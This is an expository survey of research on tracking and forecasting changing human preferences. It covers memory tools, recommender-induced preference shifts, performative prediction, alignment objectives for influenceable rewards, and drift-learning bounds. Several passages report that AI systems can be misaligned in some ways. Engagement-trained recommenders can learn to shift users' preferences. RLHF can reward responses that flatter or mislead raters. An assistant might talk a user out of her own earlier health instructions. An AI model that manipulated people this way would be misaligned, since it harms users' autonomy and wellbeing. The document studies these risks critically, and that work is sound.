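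Memory tools did not solve the problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the full history with ten passages found by keyword search lowered accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search retrieves text that resembles the question, but a conversation about a decisive event, such as a fire or an award, does not mention reply styles. It found the conversation with the decisive event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of passages would have. The two newest models also did worse when they kept notes on the user, with instructions to record changed preferences, than when they read the conversations. *STALE* (2026) tests a related failure, in which new information makes an older memory invalid without openly contradicting it.

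### Following changes or averaging over them

After both experiments, the builder of an assistant still has to choose how quickly it should respond to new answers. If it follows every change, it will fit noise, and in the harder kidney comparisons it would often adopt a new view that the person drops at the next session. Averaging over all past answers will make it miss real change. If the restaurant owner has asked for stories ten times and for plans twice since the award, a system that goes by the majority would offer stories until she had asked for plans at least eight more times. How much past data to use depends on how fast preferences change.

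A simple calculation shows what a single new answer is worth. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a person's preference between two options has changed since it was last known, and that they depart from their current preference in 10% of their answers. If they now give the opposite answer, the probability of a real change is

(0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.1) ≈ 44%.

The new answer is slightly more likely to be noise than change. If the person gives it again on another day, the probability that their preference has changed rises to 88%. For someone who departs from their preference 20% of the time, two such answers raise that probability to only 58%, so a system would need to ask inconsistent people more often before it updates.

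If a life event raises the initial chance of a change in preference from 8% to 30%, one opposite answer is enough to make a change 79% likely. So it helps if a model can recognise that a fire or an award might affect what someone wants, even if it can't guess the new preference correctly, because it could then ask.

*TEPA* (2026) tested AI agents after a user's preferences had fully reversed. Agents that kept every recorded preference succeeded only 14% of the time. Agents that always replaced the old preference with the latest one did better, but still worse than agents with no memory. The best method tested a new preference in practice before adopting it and then withdrew the old one, but it only matched having no memory.

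Asking people again can help distinguish a lasting change in preference from a passing one, but it cannot show whether the change should be followed. A participant in the kidney study who settled on a single feature out of tiredness might repeat the same simplified answer every time, as might one who settled on it after careful thought.

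## When the forecasting system changes the preferences it forecasts

A recommender system predicts which videos, posts or products a person will choose, and uses the predictions to decide what to show them. What people see affects what they later like, so the system can change the preferences it forecasts. An induced preference shift is a change in preferences that would not have happened without the system. Where such shifts occur, a forecast may be accurate because the system modelled its users well or because it moved their preferences towards the forecast.

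### Why engagement rewards influence

Developers usually train recommenders to maximise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. A myopic recommender optimises only the next choice, but a growing number use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of choices. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that this creates an incentive to shift users' preferences. Later engagement depends on later preferences, and a click earns the same reward whether the recommender found something the user already liked or changed what they liked.

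Some preferences produce more engagement because more content satisfies them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Other preferences make people easier to predict. In the usual model of choice, when one item is better than another by one unit of utility, a person with reliability β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. If people choose more consistently in some areas of taste than in others, a recommender can gain engagement by shifting them toward those areas, without learning anything more about them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever sequence of recommendations led to more clicks.

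### A simulation of induced shifts

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, or see how the same people would have changed under a different recommender, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the users. A preference in the simulation is a direction on a circle, and an item produces more engagement the closer its direction is to the user's. Users start near 130°. The consistency of their choices, β, peaks at 80° (β = 1) and 270° (β = 4). After each choice, their preferences shift towards ones that the content they expect to see would satisfy, but their current preferences limit the shift. The simulation is therefore designed so that a recommender can influence users' preferences and increase engagement by doing so.

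As a baseline, the researchers used "natural" shifts, meaning how the same users' preferences would change if their recommendations were random. They asked how much engagement each recommender's items would produce under the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the sum of these three engagement values. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated users.

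| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement and drew users into one narrow region of the circle. Its recommendations had zero value when judged by users' initial preferences and negative value when judged by the random baseline. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

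The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-term recommender lost 30%, which left its engagement below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender. The higher sum is also weak evidence that the penalty targets harmful influence, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise that sum. The experiment does show that a recommender can learn to keep users near a chosen baseline even where moving them away from it would increase engagement.

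A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so the researchers also trained a neural network to forecast the shifts. It learned from 7,500 past interaction histories, which contained only what users saw and chose. The researchers still had to specify how preferences lead to choices. The network correctly rated the penalised long-term recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but it estimated the sum for the unpenalised one at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. When the researchers trained a new unpenalised recommender on users simulated by the network, the gap was wider, with an estimate of 7.17 against a true value of 3.36. The forecasts were too favourable to the recommenders that shifted preferences most. Covariate shift is a likely reason, since such recommenders lead users into histories that rarely occur in the training data.

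### Retraining on influenced data

A system can influence its own data without planning ahead. Developers often retrain a model on recent behaviour, which the previous model may already have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

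Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of error. Each round of retraining picks the model that does best on the data its predecessor produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose that the average preference for some policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.4 plus half of the last forecast. The best new forecast is the average just observed, so

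f_{t+1} = 0.4 + 0.5 f_t.

Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, converging to 0.8 as the remaining distance halves each time. A forecast of 0.8 is exactly right, because the resulting average is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. But if a forecast of 0 has no influence, the average would have been 0.4 without the system, so the system caused half of the preference it predicted. A temporal holdout would not reveal this if the test data came from people who had already seen the forecast.

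Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move, measured by optimal transport distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. β, which is unrelated to the β in the choice formula, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For squared error, (y − θ)², β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The example has ε = 0.5 and converges. If the whole forecast fed back into preferences instead of half, the forecasts would rise by 0.4 each round until they reached the end of the scale. If people reacted against the forecast just as strongly, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 0.4.

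Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Any single forecast then misses by at least 0.5, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a mixture of models can still be stable in such cases. In this example, a forecaster could choose at random between 0.49 and 0.5. The outcomes would average about 0.5, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on them.

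Stability also differs from performative optimality, which means having the smallest error after the forecast has influenced people. Suppose the average in the example is the share of people who support the policy, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and each person's answer, scored as 1 or 0. The expected error is then 0.4 − 0.3f. It is 0.16 at the stable forecast of 0.8, but only 0.10 at a forecast of 1, which raises support to 90%. That forecast misses the average by 10 points, yet it has the smaller error because people have become more alike. A method that searches over the consequences of its own forecasts could find this solution, but ordinary retraining would not, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

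Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains why some information about uninfluenced preferences can survive retraining. He assumes that at least a small component of the target does not depend on the model, such as an item's intrinsic quality. Suitably regularised retraining then converges to the direction of this component, however strong the model's influence. The direction gives only relative sizes, so the forecast levels can still be wrong. If two policies had uninfluenced averages of 0.4 and 0.2 and each followed the rule in the example, the forecasts would settle at 0.8 and 0.4. The ranking would be correct, but each forecast would be twice the uninfluenced average.

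### Rewards that change with the person

In the model by Perdomo and colleagues, the same system always produces the same data, regardless of what people experienced before. But people's preferences depend on their past experiences, and their earlier and later preferences can conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Carroll and four co-authors, describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy might be to soothe her worries about her health. She would end up satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

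To describe such cases, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Its transition function

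T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

lets the AI system's action change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so two versions of a person can evaluate the same event differently. If no policy is best according to every version a person could become, the mathematics doesn't determine what the system should do.

One way to define influence is to compare how the reward function evolves under the system's policy with how it evolves under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the reward function evolve differently than it would under inaction.

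### What the planning horizon changes

Bob, another of the paper's examples, does not want to see conspiracy theories. Doing nothing is worth 10 to him at each step, and showing him a conspiracy theory is worth −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up his evaluations as he makes them, the totals are:

| Steps planned | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
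|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, converting him yields more reward than leaving him unconverted. The researchers prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where a person cannot return to the original one after being influenced. If the average long-run reward is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy uses the influence once the horizon is long enough for the continuing gain to outweigh the one-time initial loss.

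Longer planning also makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent that plans five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes twenty. But short horizons have risks too. Clickbait gets an immediate click and damages the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose it. A recommender with a longer horizon can take that damage into account, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The effect of changing the horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and no single horizon eliminates every kind.

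### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, for a news reader and for Derek. Derek wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and he would pursue poetry only if the AI system encouraged him.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
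| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him | Do nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
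| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

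Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through each moment judges it, and recommenders trained on clicks come close to using it. Real-time reward permits Bob's conversion because his later approval outweighs his earlier objection. Final reward is even more permissive because it gives his earlier objection no weight. The researchers liken standard RLHF to final reward because human raters judge a response after reading it. A response can then get a high rating by flattering or misleading the rater.

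Initial reward ignores all later changes in preferences, but it can still give the system a reason to cause them. Derek's initial self wants him to become a poet, and the system can grant that wish only by turning him into someone who hates the result. The objective can also lock preferences in. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind on his own. Retraining the reward model might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for more of the same.

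Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people change without the system. It still fails Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the system, and it still serves the reader clickbait, because the reader would have kept their trust. Myopic reward fails in both cases too. Privileged reward works only if someone has picked the right version of the person. The researchers put coherent extrapolated volition in this category.

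The constrained objective and ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability) do well on all three examples by leaving people alone. ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every version of the person. Among the policies that pass this test, it rules out any policy if another is better according to one version and no worse according to the rest. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. Leaving people alone is too cautious for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

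Caution can also prevent influence that a person would later welcome. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Her reward numbers are the same as Bob's, so any general formula that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Most people would probably judge the two cases differently because of what the influence consists of, which the reward numbers don't capture.

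### Measured and simulated influence

These examples show what a system could gain from influence, but not how much influence real systems have. Researchers have studied recommenders for longer than chatbots, but experiments and observational studies of recommenders have produced conflicting results. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, note that reviews of echo chambers have not reached a firm conclusion. For language models, they cite experiments in which writing or searching with a model changed people's opinions or made those opinions less diverse. The change in reported values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the 2026 study of conversations with a model, was short-lived.

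Such experiments test only half of a feedback loop in which models influence people and then learn from those same people. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, reduces their diversity, and may eventually lock a population into a false belief. They support this hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real users.

In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The people make noisy observations and report their beliefs to the system, which combines them and reports back. The system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂. The error is that people treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. In one round trip, one unit of evidence becomes

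(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

units. If this number is above 1, early evidence multiplies faster than new observations can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The threshold resembles the retraining condition for squared error, since in both cases trouble starts when a round trip amplifies the influence. However, the model assumes that people never notice the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to the opinion of each person as a group grows.

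The simulation used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an authority that read and summarised all their opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, one of which was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. But the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority, trust it and update their views, and they had no outside evidence and could not talk to one another. ProgressGym's co-evolution task also uses simulated people, so it tests algorithms and does not measure influence on real people.

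The only real-world data in the paper come from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, reasoning that new versions had learned from more recent human data. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, though for the last one the result depended on the measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

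This is weak evidence that people's preferences changed. Someone who asks about fewer moral topics may hold the same moral views as before. A new version may also be better at some tasks and worse at others, which would change what people use it for even without a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the declines occurred, and call for randomised trials. They suggest that researchers outside the AI companies could run such a trial with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for some users.

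### The missing baseline

Proposals to limit induced preference shifts need a baseline for acceptable change, and better measurement alone will not supply one. Carroll and colleagues want developers to forecast the shifts a recommender would cause before deployment, and to penalise departures from "safe" ones. Each candidate baseline for "safe" has drawbacks. Using people's initial preferences treats all change as suspect, including learning and growing up. Random recommendations avoid a deliberate push, but people don't ordinarily get their content at random, and in the simulation these recommendations also shifted users' preferences. The researchers offer them only as an approximation to an ideal user who could consider everything available.

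Inaction is no easier to define, because a news feed has to show something, and even a feed sorted by date affects what people read. In the clickbait example, the 2024 paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed based on upvotes would probably show it. The researchers call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Data collected after deployment may not reveal the baseline at all. In the retraining example, the average preference was 0.4 plus half the last forecast, and the uninfluenced preference was 0.4. But suppose instead that people would support the policy at 0.8 if left alone, and that any forecast pulls them halfway towards it. The average is then

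0.8 + 0.5 (f − 0.8) = 0.4 + 0.5f,

which is the same formula. Retraining produces the same forecasts in both cases, yet in one the final 0.8 is twice the uninfluenced value, and in the other it is exactly right. To tell the two apart, a company would have to withhold the forecast from a randomly chosen group. Even this would measure only the direct effect, because people in that group would still talk to friends who had seen it.

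Knowing the baseline would not settle which influence is acceptable either. People acquire addictions and believe false rumours without any AI system. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and that many people consider this legitimate. They propose governing how preferences develop, so that the process stays coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. But the influence may also shape that reflection, so Bob the conspiracy theorist might sincerely endorse how he came to his beliefs.

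The 2024 paper suggests letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly, so they could say in advance which influences they would accept. Alice's instruction to refuse her later orders is similar, but she still wants the fast food when she places those orders.

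## How fast preferences can change before a model falls behind

A model that keeps receiving new answers can follow changing preferences if they change slowly enough for the number of answers it gets. Computer scientists have studied this limit since the early 1990s as the problem of learning a moving target. Most of this theory leaves out a system's influence on its users. For example, *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) assumes that an imaginary adversary chooses the whole sequence of targets before the learner receives any data, so the learner's predictions cannot affect the targets.

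### Following a moving target

In Helmbold and Long's model, the learner gets one case at a time, predicts a yes-or-no answer and then receives the correct one. The answers contain no noise. The cases always come from the same distribution, but the correct answers may change slightly after every example, which makes this pure concept shift. The drift rate D is the largest share of cases whose answer can change from one example to the next, so D = 0.000001 means that at most one case in a million changes.

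The difficulty also depends on the capacity of the class of models the learner chooses from. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A linear rule with 999 features has d = 1,000.

Helmbold and Long study a learner that uses only the most recent m examples and picks the model that disagrees with the fewest of them. They prove that it can keep its error rate below ε if the drift rate D is at most about ε²/d, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For linear rules, no algorithm can do this if D exceeds a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has.

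The argument for this limit uses the example of a water truck on a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, and nobody knows which. Each minute, someone picks a random point on the road and predicts whether it is wet. The first time the point lies behind the truck, the prediction is a coin toss. The result shows whether the truck is spraying, so every later prediction is easy. With d trucks on d roads there are d coin tosses, because checking one road reveals nothing about the others. A preference model has the same problem when views on many unrelated questions are changing at once.

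People's answers are noisy, though, as the repeated kidney comparisons showed. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) allows for noise and lets the whole distribution P(x, y) drift, so it covers both covariate shift and concept shift. It measures the learner's error relative to the best model in the class. The tolerable drift then falls to about ε³/d, which the paper proves is within a logarithmic factor of the most that any learner can tolerate. If only the inputs drift and the answers are noise-free, the tolerable drift is again about ε²/d. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives an algorithm for inputs and answers that drift together, with error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

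### The best training window

A simple calculation explains where the third power comes from. With noisy answers, m examples leave a sampling error of about √(d/m). The oldest of them is m steps out of date, so the distribution may have moved by up to Dm since then. The learner's error, beyond that of the best model in the class, is therefore at most about

E(m) = √(d/m) + Dm.

More examples reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the resulting bound:

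m* = (d / 4D²)^(1/3) and E(m*) = 3 (dD/4)^(1/3) ≈ 1.89 (dD)^(1/3).

For d = 1,000 and D = 0.000001, with all constants set to 1:

| Examples used | Sampling error | Staleness | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 30,000 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 63,000 (best) | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 200,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A window half or twice as long as the best one raises the bound by only 11 to 14%, so a rough choice is good enough. But training on all million examples gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. If the complexity is ten times higher (d = 10,000), the best window grows to about 136,000 examples and the bound rises to 0.41.

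The version by Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, keeps the constants:

E ≤ 3 ((C + C′)/2)^(2/3) (dD)^(1/3) + D.

C depends on the class of models and C′ on how certain the guarantee has to be. The bound is 0.19, as before, if they add up to 1, and 0.48 if they add up to 4. The figures in the table are therefore only illustrative. The formula is more useful for working out how the bound changes with d and D.

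Mohri and Muñoz Medina also measure drift differently. Earlier work used the L₁ distance, which counts every change in the distribution. They use the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss L(h) for any model h in the class H:

disc(P, P′) = max over h in H of |L_P(h) − L_P′(h)|.

Suppose survey respondents switch from computers to phones, but the device is unrelated to their answers and no model in the class uses it. The L₁ distance would be at its maximum, but the discrepancy would be zero. The discrepancy-based bound is never looser than one based on L₁ distance. It still requires independent examples, a bounded loss and a known limit on the discrepancy between one example and the next.

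### When the drift rate is unknown

The rate at which people's preferences drift is usually unknown. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a way to choose how many recent examples to train on without knowing it. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it estimates the discrepancy between the r examples in the window and the latest 2r. If the difference is small enough to be sampling error, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and trains on the latest r.

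For yes-or-no answers, the algorithm can measure the difference by reversing every answer in the newer half of the window and fitting one model to both halves. If nothing has changed, the reversed answers contradict the older ones and no model can do much better than chance, so a model that fits both halves well is evidence of drift.

The resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest value, over all windows, of

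√(d/r) + the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in the window,

plus a small extra term. This can be much better than a bound based on D. If answers to a few questions flip back and forth, every step counts as drift, but the distribution never moves far from today's, so the algorithm can safely use old data. And if there is no drift at all, a million examples reduce the sampling error in the example to 0.03, whereas a method committed to D = 0.000001 would still discard most of them.

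Mazzetto and Upfal assume nothing about the drift, but they do assume that examples are independent and that sampling error shrinks at a known rate for all models in the class at once. Finding the best-fitting model can also be computationally infeasible, and the algorithm must then approximate the difference, which weakens the guarantee. Even without this approximation, the guarantee is loose because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. With d = 1,000 and the other constants at 1, that term alone stays above 1 until the window exceeds 441,000 examples. They also prove that, for any algorithm, there are sequences of distributions on which it can do no better than the formula, apart from constants.

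Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also estimates the sampling error from the data, for example when tracking the shares of people who choose each answer to a survey question. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a computationally efficient method for learning linear rules from noisy answers. Its error again contains the cube root of the drift rate, now divided by the margin, the gap between the cases and the boundary of the rule. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) studies separate windows for different participants in a shared system, but notes that choosing a window under unknown drift still relies on the assumption about sampling error.

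### Complexity, drift and the supply of data

D counts change per example, whereas preferences change over calendar time. If they drift by v per year and a developer collects r examples per year, then D = v/r and the bound becomes

E ≈ 1.89 (dv/r)^(1/3).

Helmbold and Long suggest reading their results as a guide to how often one must sample when the target drifts continuously. Their example is a factory whose machines slowly go out of alignment, where inspecting every product would cost too much.

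| Complexity d | Drift per year v | Examples per year r | Best window | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 7.6 months | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 16 months | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 7.6 months | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 6 months | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 400,000 | 3.8 months | 0.19 |

The bound stays level only if the number of examples a year, r, grows as fast as complexity times drift, dv. If complexity and drift both double, the developer needs four times as many examples a year. Complexity can therefore grow too fast for the data to keep up, even when the amount of data grows every year. Suppose d grows by 20% a year, and v and r by 10% each. The ratio dv/r then grows by 20% a year. Because the bound depends on the cube root of this ratio, it takes about 11 years to double. For the same reason, halving the bound with d and v fixed takes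 eight times as many examples a year.

A model needs many more examples when the answers are noisy. For d = 1,000 and v = 0.1, keeping the bound at 0.1 takes 675,000 noisy examples a year, but 40,000 would be enough with noise-free answers, because the sampling error is then about d/m instead of √(d/m).

A developer can keep d, the complexity of the model class, low by using a simpler class. But the bound covers only the gap to the best model in that class. If preferences come to depend on more things, a simple class may no longer contain a good model, and its lowest achievable error will rise. The formula gives no useful limit for very large models. With d at a billion and D at one in a million, it gives about 19, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large neural networks often predict well despite this, so the formula is better for judging the direction of the trade-off than for estimating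 a particular system's error.

### Forecasting without new answers

These results apply to a learner that keeps getting new answers until it makes its prediction, whereas a model making a long-run forecast gets none after its cutoff. If preferences drift by at most v per year, a fixed model's error rate can rise by up to v every year, regardless of its size or how much data it had. At v = 0.1, the error rate could rise by 50 percentage points within five years. The rise may be much smaller, since this is a worst-case bound, but a forecaster who knows only that drift is slow can't tell which way preferences will go.

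To do better, a forecaster needs the change to follow a stable rule. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, and also Mazzetto and Upfal, cite an earlier algorithm by Yoav Freund and Yishay Mansour that gets better results when the distribution keeps changing in a constant direction. Suppose that support for a policy follows a straight line and each survey has a standard error of 1 point. If two surveys are a year apart, extrapolating ten years past the later one gives a standard error of about 15 points. If they are ten years apart, the standard error is only about 2 points. An older survey that a tracker would discard can therefore make the forecast much more precise, but only if the line really is straight.

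### How preference models age

Few studies measure ageing directly. One that does, *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), predicts which of two Reddit comments will get more net votes from a particular community. Its model uses 19 attributes, such as formality, humour and concern for tradition. A large language model rewrote comments to vary one attribute at a time, and small models learned to recognise the differences. The preference model then learned how much each community cares about each attribute. The researchers gradually withdrew the attribute signals during training, so the finished model works without them.

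The models were trained on data from 2022 and tested on data from January 2023. In the table, Dialog-RPT is a standard reward model that uses only the post and the comment. ValueScope adds information about time, and PrefPalette-Score adds the attribute scores as text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Ordinary test | January 2023 | Loss in points | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
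|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog-RPT | 80.9% | 56.2% | 24.7 | 80% |
| ValueScope | 83.7% | 68.0% | 15.7 | 47% |
| PrefPalette-Score | 84.0% | 68.0% | 16.0 | 47% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% | 15.6 | 45% |

Li, Sclar and colleagues conclude that the attributes make preference models more robust over time, and they also suggest that training with information about time helps. The second claim fits the results better, because ValueScope, which doesn't use the attributes, lost almost exactly as much accuracy as PrefPalette. PrefPalette led it by 1.2 points in the ordinary test and 1.3 points in January.

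A fall of 16 points within a year is too large to attribute to changing tastes alone. January's discussions covered new topics, a form of covariate shift. If some comments in the ordinary test came from the same discussions as the training comments, they would also have been unusually easy to predict. Testing on 2022 discussions not used in training would help distinguish these effects from ageing.

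The result can still be compared with the theory. The discrepancy is the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class, so it was at least about 0.16 if the two tests sampled comments in the same way. The middle of 2022 is roughly half a year before January 2023, so steady drift at that pace would come to about 0.3 a year, three times the value of v in the example. At that rate, with d = 1,000 and 100,000 examples a year (the most pairs PrefPalette's data include for any one community), the bound would be 0.27.

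A model may not age at a steady rate, though. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained a recommender on interactions from before 2022 and tested it on later ones. Its ranking score, which is higher when the item a user chose appears nearer the top of a list of ten, was 3% below its initial level after one week and 8% below after one month. At the first week's pace, the loss after a month would have been about 13%. The term Dm would overstate the staleness here because it assumes that every step moves further away. The score kept falling, with substantial losses after one and three years. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, error also grew after training, by a few points in about a week.

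### How often to retrain

Even with enough new answers, retraining costs money and can make a system unstable. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that infrequent retraining can be enough when the data distribution stays fixed. If a developer retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on examples, the total error is at most twice what it would be with retraining after every example. A million examples then require only about 20 rounds of retraining. The proof also assumes that the model class contains a perfect model and that average error never rises with more data.

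Under drift, this schedule would fail because the gaps keep growing. A model retrained after eight years would not be retrained for another eight, and preferences drifting at 0.1 a year could move by 0.8 in that time. Sima and colleagues give separate guarantees for gradual drift and for a limited number of sudden changes. They also prove that, without prior knowledge of the environment, no retraining rule comes close to the best one in every environment. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it chooses a window for one moment, has no limit on retraining, and relies on a known rate at which sampling error shrinks.

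### Sudden breaks

A sudden break violates the assumption that each step is small. If a fifth of all answers change overnight, D for that step is 0.2, and a bound that applies this value to every step is too loose to be useful. The old data become misleading all at once, and how long the model stays behind depends on how soon new data can replace them.

Suppose that d = 1,000 and a model has learned from a million examples without drift, so its sampling error is 0.03. A break of 0.2 raises its error bound to 0.23. A model trained only on answers from after the break has a lower bound once it has about 18,600 of them, which takes just over two months at 100,000 a year. After a break of 0.05, the new model needs about 150,000 examples, which takes a year and a half. Smaller breaks add less error but take longer to correct because the new model needs more data. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm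 doesn't have to be told when a break happens, but it also can't adjust until there is enough data to distinguish the change from sampling error.

Systems that choose what to show people must also decide when to experiment. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study a seller who learns about demand by varying prices while older information becomes less useful. They find that the revenue the seller can achieve depends on whether demand changes smoothly or in bursts, and that the two cases call for markedly different pricing policies.

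*PEARL* (2026) tests a method that selectively forgets outdated preferences. Its main experiments reverse some simulated users' preferences all at once. In another test, the preferences of 75% of users reverse over three rounds and then stay fixed. The method explores more during the change and falls behind a greedy method that always picks the option that looks best. It overtakes the greedy method in the fourth round and leads by 3.6 points in the tenth. If preferences had kept changing, the gains from exploring might never have made up for the early losses.

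The trend in a preference can change abruptly without a sudden change in its level. When the decline in implicit bias against gay people stopped in mid-2020, the average hardly moved, so a model that kept receiving new answers could have followed it easily. But the forecast made at the end of that year assumed the decline would continue, and no amount of data from before the decline stopped could have corrected it.

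## Whether the world can grow more complex faster than models

The drift bound treats complexity, drift and the supply of data as separate quantities, so a developer with enough data and computing power might keep up. In a 2024 workshop paper, however, the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", which holds that for many problems the world is far larger than any agent that has to learn about it. They also argue that the computing power that allows larger models makes the world more complex. If this applies to preferences, larger models may not improve long-run forecasts.

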